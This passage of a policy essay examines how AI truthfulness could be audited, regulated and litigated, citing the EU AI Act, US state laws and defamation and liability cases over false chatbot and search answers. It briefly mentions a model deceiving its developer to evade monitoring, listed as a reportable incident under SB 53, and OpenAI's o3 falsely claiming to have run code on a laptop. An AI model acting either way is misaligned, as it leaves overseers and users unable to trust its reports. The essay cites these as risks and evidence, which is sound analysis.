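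Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis, because an auditor can be right about one part and wrongly treat it as representative of the whole. They call this an *abstraction error*. In one form, *configuration drift*, the weights stay the same while the company changes the system prompt, the filters, the routing between models or the search engine. In another, individually safe components form an unsafe system. Truthfulness has close counterparts to both. Anthropic's three product changes in spring 2026 resemble the first, and the accurate summary of three unrepresentative migraine trials resembles the second.

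The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spends a few weeks on one system, with API access and limited internal information | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on one or more systems and the company's practices, with internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
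| AAL-3 | Works with the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods designed to detect deliberate deception by the company | No |

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud. In a conversation for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. A company could easily cheat this way on a truthfulness test of its product by giving the auditor's account a better model or a more expensive search service, without changing the weights.

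An AVERI audit would cover only some false answers. Brundage and colleagues name false medical information among the failures that developers must prevent. But when they compared their list of risks with 300 recent incidents, they set aside those that did little harm, including a machine learning book with made-up citations. An auditor following the proposal would probably investigate a pattern of dangerous medical advice, but not how often a system gives wrong dates or unsupported links in everyday use.

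### A standard for truthfulness

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, addressed those everyday errors by proposing a standard and institutions to apply it. Under this standard, AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The institutions would evaluate systems before release and again in real use.

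What a system could feasibly have known depends on its tools. If a model without search wrongly gives 1915 as Shannon's birth year, its training data may have contained nothing better, although it could still have expressed doubt. The error is harder to excuse if the assistant could have looked up the date. If it searched and the only page it found gave 1915, the error is hardly negligent. The same model can therefore produce the same false sentence in two deployments and meet the standard in only one. A certificate issued before release would have to specify which tools the system had.

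Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. This danger is greater for the recent political stories that NewsGuard tests than for questions with settled answers, such as most of those in SimpleQA, because someone has to decide what is false in the stories while the facts are still in dispute.

### How the proposals handle the three cases

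Auditors can't examine a deployment of a downloadable model until they find it. Anyone who downloads the model can rewrite the instructions, remove filters and retrain the weights. An audit of the model itself can take place before release. After release, anyone can examine the weights, so the problem of access that Casper and colleagues describe disappears. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their main framework, noting that such models raise different problems. Rules for large developers might apply to the company that published the model but not to a person who downloads and deploys it.

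An auditor can't know which set-up a deployer will choose but can test several likely ones. The most useful tests would give the model no documents, documents that contain the answer, documents that don't, and documents that give a false answer. The results would show how badly the model can go wrong when the search is poor, and a careful deployer could use them to choose between models. They would not predict the deployed system's error rate, because that also depends on the quality of the search.

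A model audit is least useful for the search assistant, because it leaves out the index. But an audit of the deployment soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If every change to the index counted as breaking an important assumption, the findings would expire daily.

One solution is to attach the finding to an error rate that the company must keep measuring. With 200 new questions a day and a true error rate of 10%, each day's result would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and a week's combined result to within 1.6. The auditor could certify that the weekly rate had stayed below, say, 12%, but could not say the same of any single day. An audit of the company can also check whether staff test changes before release and can reverse them, which question sets can't show. This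 matters because a company's own tests can miss faults, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code.

Responsibility for the retailer's chatbot is divided. The retailer has the instructions, the refund documents and usually the conversation logs, while the firm that supplies the model has the weights and may replace the model. A model audit can't reveal that the refund policy is out of date. To spare smaller companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending threshold that would exclude nearly every retailer. Brundage and colleagues also exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models, but they count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model by adding features such as tool use. A search start-up that rents its model might therefore be included.

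Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model or system it builds on has also been audited. This is too strict for a narrow question such as how often the chatbot misstates the refund policy. A tester can measure that by asking a few hundred realistic questions, without examining the weights. An audit of the underlying model or system would help with questions the tester did not think to ask. It could also establish whether the model's owner announces changes, which affects when the retailer should repeat the test. Coordinated audits, as Mökander and colleagues propose, fit this case best, but the retailer would have to persuade a much larger supplier to share its results.

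### What the EU AI Act regulates

European law regulates models and systems separately. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds components, such as a user interface. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product has to meet both sets of rules. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules can apply to agents.

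The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could have large effects across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The experts who led drafting of its safety chapter assumed the stricter duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

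The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems", but several of its measures reach into the deployment:

- Developers should test a model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, for example with the same access to tools.
- A developer that runs its own product should monitor the model as part of that product.
- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office should include the system prompt. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* reads this as covering the prompts of all the developer's own systems that use the model.
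- Evaluators should get adequate access, including to the model's internal activity where appropriate. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

These measures come close to what a good truthfulness audit would need, but the chapter does not require such an audit. It lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among possible sources of risk, but the risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could add another, such as false medical answers that endanger public health. However, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Weaker models also make up facts, so a developer could reasonably argue that ordinary hallucination is not a systemic risk.

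The EU AI Act's accuracy rule, *Article 15*, applies to systems rather than models. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum score, specifies no test, and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. Without a common metric, providers could choose the one that makes their system look most accurate.

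The rule also leaves out most chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A system that answers general questions or explains a refund policy would not normally count as high-risk. The Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, but the ban does not require anyone to measure how often a system is wrong.

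The accuracy rule is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Unfinished technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

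In the three cases, then, the Act would require little testing for false answers:

| Case | Rules for models | Rules for systems | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Apply to the developer, since a download counts as placing the model on the market | Apply to the stranger, if anyone can find them | Only if the stranger's service is high-risk |
| Search assistant | Apply to the company | Apply to the same company | Not normally |
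| Retailer's chatbot | Apply to the firm that supplies the model | Apply to whoever provides the chatbot under its own name | Not normally |

### State laws in the United States

According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), three US states had passed laws by August 2026 requiring safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, which are documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit serious risks. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

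| Law | Main duties for large developers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

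None of these duties requires a test of truthfulness. The laws are close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because they put duties on large companies, such as the developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue covered by New York's law. SB 53 comes closest to addressing honesty. Its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not a model deceiving a customer about a refund.

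Brundage and colleagues judge that the European code fully covers unintended behavior by AI systems, while the California and New York laws cover it only partly. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues more broadly that no US law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If so, a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

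The Illinois audits could still become useful for truthfulness, but only if developers make relevant promises in their published frameworks, because auditors will presumably compare each developer's conduct with its framework. A developer could promise to publish error rates for the same questions with and without search, using the settings that customers get. An independent auditor could then confirm that the developer had run the tests as described and had not left out bad results.

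Federal policy is harder to assess. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of advanced models based on unspecified criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether factual accuracy is one of them.

The executive branch is actively considering a proposal for a self-regulatory organization for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind all developers of the most advanced models, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could require every member to run the same test for false answers, with and without search, and could update the questions without new legislation. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would stifle innovation. Because the rules would bind only developers, they would cover the company behind the search assistant but not the retailer or the stranger.

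## Who is legally liable for a false answer?

Audits and regulation are meant to prevent harm. Once a false answer has done damage, liability law decides who has to correct it or pay for it. Up to five parties may be responsible:

| Possible defendant | How it can contribute to a false answer |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a model that misreads pages or invents facts |
| Deployer, the company that offers the assistant | Writes poor instructions or supplies outdated documents |
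| Search provider | Returns the wrong page |
| Publisher of the source | Puts a false statement on the page |
| User | Relies on the answer, or repeats it, without checking |

One company often fills several of these roles. Google trains the model, runs the search engine and publishes the summary, so a court that holds Google liable doesn't need to decide which role made it liable. Some claimants sue because a false answer about them damaged their reputation, and others because they relied on a false answer and lost money.

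### Google's AI answers in German courts

The most recent ruling came from the regional court in Aachen on September 24, 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to a doctor. These concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, but Google declined to act, even after a letter from a lawyer. The court then temporarily prohibited three versions of the text.

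The court held Google responsible because it provides the AI search and had ignored two warnings. It added that Google would have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Relying on an AI to find such errors is optimistic as a general rule, since most of the models Qiu and colleagues tested were poor at spotting errors in a text. A better check, which the court also had in mind, is to compare the answer with the pages it drew on.

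The Aachen court followed a judgment of May 28, 2026 by the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). In the Munich case, when someone typed in the name of a publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes", described the supposed scam and advised its victims what to do. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source the overview listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

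German law distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers" (Vetrugno, 2026). Courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages.

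Google argued that users could see the links and check them. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, and that an overview would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link. It added that if Google were not liable, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the claims.

The court ordered Google to stop but not to pay damages, and the order did not depend on whether Google was at fault. Because the publisher had complained, the court did not decide whether the duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint. It refused to prohibit two of the claims. The first, that the publisher worked with a debt collector, was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. The second, that the publisher sold subscriptions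 and collected debts by dubious means, did not appear in either overview. Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI search answers that listed cheap imitations of its products. The court held that the search company did not control the content of the answers or present them as its own advertising, and only provided the technical means to show other sites' content.

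These rulings may conflict less than Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests when it describes them as two markedly different views of AI search. The question in trademark law is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than whether it made a statement. The Berlin answers also summarized comparisons that the pages contained, while the worst claims in Munich appeared on no page. The perfume company had also made clear that its case was not about a failure to act on a warning.

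### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

A deployer can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers even if it did not train the model. On May 12, 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a suit by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic. The clinic's chatbot had told a visitor that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

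The clinic blamed the technology, arguing that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only texts from the clinic's website and that those texts did not contain the error. The website did describe some of the clinic's other doctors as specialists, so the model may have given that title to the wrong doctors. The clinic also said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answer.

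The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic had enough control over for its answers to count as the clinic's own conduct. The clinic showed that control after the complaint, when it had the chatbot changed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The clinic argued that people know AI makes mistakes, but the association won on every point. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

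The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly stated that Air Canada gave no such refunds after travel.

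Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt should have followed the link. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline owed Moffatt reasonable care and gave him false information on which he reasonably relied. It saw no reason he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

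The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline's 2022 chatbot may not have used a large language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A correct link beside a false answer did not protect the airline, just as it did not protect Google in Munich.

Users can be liable when they pass a false answer on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases invented by ChatGPT and stood by them when questioned. Lawyers remain responsible for checking what they submit to a court, whatever tool produced it.

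### Defamation suits in the United States

Damages for a false statement about a person are harder to win in the United States, where the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Public figures have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

In the newest decision, on July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements by Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the statements allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault and arguments for his execution. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. Courts generally assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations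 are true, so the judge has not found that Google defamed him.

One of his allegations, which he got from the chatbot itself, is that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. The judge declined to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that an AI tool can examine its own programming. But there is little reason to trust such an account, since OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have. Google's internal records would be much better evidence.

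Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled before any court ruled on liability, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

A court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in OpenAI's favor in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit from a web link. ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

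The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had seen signs in the conversation that this answer was unreliable. Walters had also failed to show negligence or actual malice, and he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

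The Georgia ruling should not be read as a general license to publish errors under a disclaimer. ChatGPT invented the accusation without using search, and a reader who sees the same claim beside a link to a news site has more reason to believe it. The Georgia court was also deciding whether OpenAI had to pay, which required fault, while the Munich court was deciding whether Google had to stop, which did not.

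The suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is closer to the Munich case. The company sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, and Wolf River alleges that the linked pages did not support the claim about it. Unlike Walters, the company says it lost customers who had seen the false claim. The parties first disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and by late 2025 neither court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

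### Section 230: a quotation, a summary and an invented sentence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a search engine over a false page in its results. The protection does not cover information that the service is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

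Suppose a user asks whether a builder named Lee has a criminal record. Four answers show how the result may depend on who introduced the falsehood:

| What the page contains | What the assistant shows | Likely result for the assistant's operator |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that Lee was convicted of fraud | The passage, word for word | Protected |
| The same false statement | A summary in new words that Lee was convicted | Unsettled, with a good argument for protection |
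| A true statement that Lee was acquitted | A summary that Lee was convicted | Probably not protected |
| Nothing about Lee | An invented sentence that Lee was convicted | Probably not protected |

A summary is hard to classify because the operator's model produces the wording, but the facts may all come from elsewhere. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, a summary that rewords a false page arguably adds nothing unlawful, but one that reports an acquittal as a conviction does. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI writing loses protection when it goes beyond selecting, analyzing or digesting other people's content. His remark was not a ruling, and even under his approach a summary might keep its protection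 as a kind of digest.

Liability is hardest to decide when a system combines true pages into a false statement. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result placed a man's name right after words about a child sex offense, because two unrelated court cases appeared next to each other in the source. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only trimmed and displayed someone else's text. Google could argue the same about an AI Overview, but if the overview states outright that a company is being sued, nobody else wrote that sentence, and readers see no gap between excerpts to show that it combines separate passages.

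If courts adopt this approach, tests of grounding would bear directly on liability, because a false claim would have a better chance of protection if the cited page supports it. An operator would then be legally safer if its system faithfully repeated a false page than if it tried to correct the page and introduced a new mistake, even though a system that attempts corrections may give users fewer false answers.

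### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity.

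Several companies can be liable for the same defect. If a health app uses another firm's language model, the app's maker is liable for the app and the model's developer may be liable for a defective component. A digital service the app needs to function, such as search, can also count as a component. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

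Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. That defense fails if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies another firm's product takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer. This could matter for a deployer that retrains a model, though courts will have to decide how much change is substantial.

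A claimant who presents a plausible case can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

These rules would help few of the claimants described so far, because the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes property used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim by themselves. The directive would not cover Moffatt's lost refund or the harm to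 the Munich publisher's reputation.

Even when a false answer causes an injury, it may be unclear whether the product was defective. The directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old directive over a newspaper health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. If an AI system misread "minutes" as "hours", its developer could argue that this too was bad information. The injured person could reply that the software is meant to read pages correctly, so the misreading is a defect. The injured person's argument seems stronger, but no court has had the chance to test it under the new directive.

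In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss or damage to reputation therefore still depend mainly on national law.

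### False statements as inaccurate personal data

People in the EU can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data corrected. It covers only individuals, so the Munich court could not apply it to the publisher, but someone in the Aachen doctor's position could use it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024 because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain answers but could not correct the date. In March 2025 the group filed another complaint, this one on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had told him that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this false claim with true details about his family and home town.

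ChatGPT had gained web search by the time of the second complaint and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false data might remain in the model. Adding a filter or search tool to the deployed system can stop the harm without changing the weights, and this may be sufficient if the law requires only accurate output. If the weights count as personal data, the developer may have to retrain the model, which is far more expensive and may not reliably remove one false association.

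### A bank's assistant misreads a correct page

Suppose a bank rents a model from a developer and connects it to another company's search service. A customer asks the bank's assistant for the deadline to apply for a €600 government savings bonus. The search service returns the government's page, which correctly says March 31, but the model answers May 31 and links to the page. The customer applies in April and doesn't get the bonus.

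The government and the search service have good defenses, because the page was right and the service found it. The search service would have a weaker defense if it had sent the model its own summary with the wrong date.

The bank is the most likely defendant. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the bank gave its customer false information through its own website, and she could reasonably rely on that information despite the link. Under the reasoning in Hamm, it does not matter that the model is someone else's. A prominent instruction to confirm all deadlines would help the bank, but less than the warnings helped OpenAI, because the journalist in *Walters* doubted the answer and checked it, while this customer believed the bank and lost money.

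A claim against the developer would be harder. The customer probably has no contract with the developer, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The Product Liability Directive excludes such losses, but it might apply if a pharmacy's assistant misread a dose in the same way and injured a customer. The GDPR would not help with the savings bonus because the deadline is not personal data, but it could apply if the assistant misread a credit report and told the customer she had defaulted on a loan.

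In the United States, the bank probably couldn't use Section 230 to protect itself by arguing that the government provided the information, because the government's page was correct. It might instead argue that the developer's model was the provider, since the model wrote the sentence. The customer could reply that the bank helped create the answer through its instructions and choice of tools, and offered it as its own advice.

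The bank has to identify the faulty component only if it tries to recover the €600 from the developer. It would then need to show that the correct page reached the model, that its own prompt didn't cause the error, and that the contract doesn't exclude the claim. Without a log of the retrieved text, it could not prove the first.

### Should the developer, the deployer or both pay?

The deployer should arguably pay for the harm because it chose to offer the assistant and the customer knows whom to contact. The deployer can also fix many errors quickly, as the clinic did with an instruction and a filter. But it can't retrain the model, and a small deployer may not be able to pay for serious harm.

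The case for making the developer pay is that the developer can reduce errors in thousands of products at once and can usually afford insurance. But the developer doesn't see each deployer's documents and may not know what customers ask. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model might also refuse to serve hospitals or banks, where a reliable assistant could be especially useful.

Both the bank that deploys a model and the model's developer need an incentive to prevent errors. Suppose misread pages cost one bank's customers €100,000 a year. A checking tool would cost the bank €20,000 a year and prevent €60,000 of those losses. Better training would cost the developer €2 million a year and prevent 30% of the remaining €40,000, or €12,000 per bank. If 500 such banks use the model, the training would prevent €6 million in losses a year, so both measures would save more than they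 cost.

If only the banks are liable, each has a reason to buy the checking tool. The developer could pay for the training by charging each bank €4,000 more, but the banks will agree only if they can tell that the new model reads pages better. If only the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the model, but the banks have little reason to pay for checks. The developer could require the checks in its contracts, but it would then have to make sure 500 banks carried them out.

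Either rule works only if customers claim compensation. If one misled customer in twenty did so and losses were spread evenly, the bank would pay €5,000 a year instead of €100,000, and the €20,000 tool would no longer save it money. Most people will not go to court over €600, which is an argument for suits by consumer associations like the one in Hamm.

Critics of strict liability fear it would eliminate useful products. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, while a chatbot company could not remove generated answers without giving up its whole service. The Munich court noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible. The danger also depends on the remedy, because blocking a specific falsehood after a complaint costs far less than paying damages for every unreported error.

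For losses like the customer's €600, it seems best for the bank to pay her and then be able to recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. She doesn't have to find out how the assistant works, and the developer still has a reason to improve it. The contract could settle most disputes in advance with the sufficient-context test. If the retrieved text contained the answer and the model misread it, the developer would pay. If the text did not contain the answer, the bank would pay, unless the model had been instructed to say so and did not. The contract would also have to require logs and advance notice of changes to the model.

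A large bank might get such terms, but a small company that rents the same model usually has to accept the developer's standard contract. The Product Liability Directive stops companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract, but it leaves them largely free to divide the cost among themselves. A small deployer may therefore have to pay for a misreading that only the developer could have prevented.
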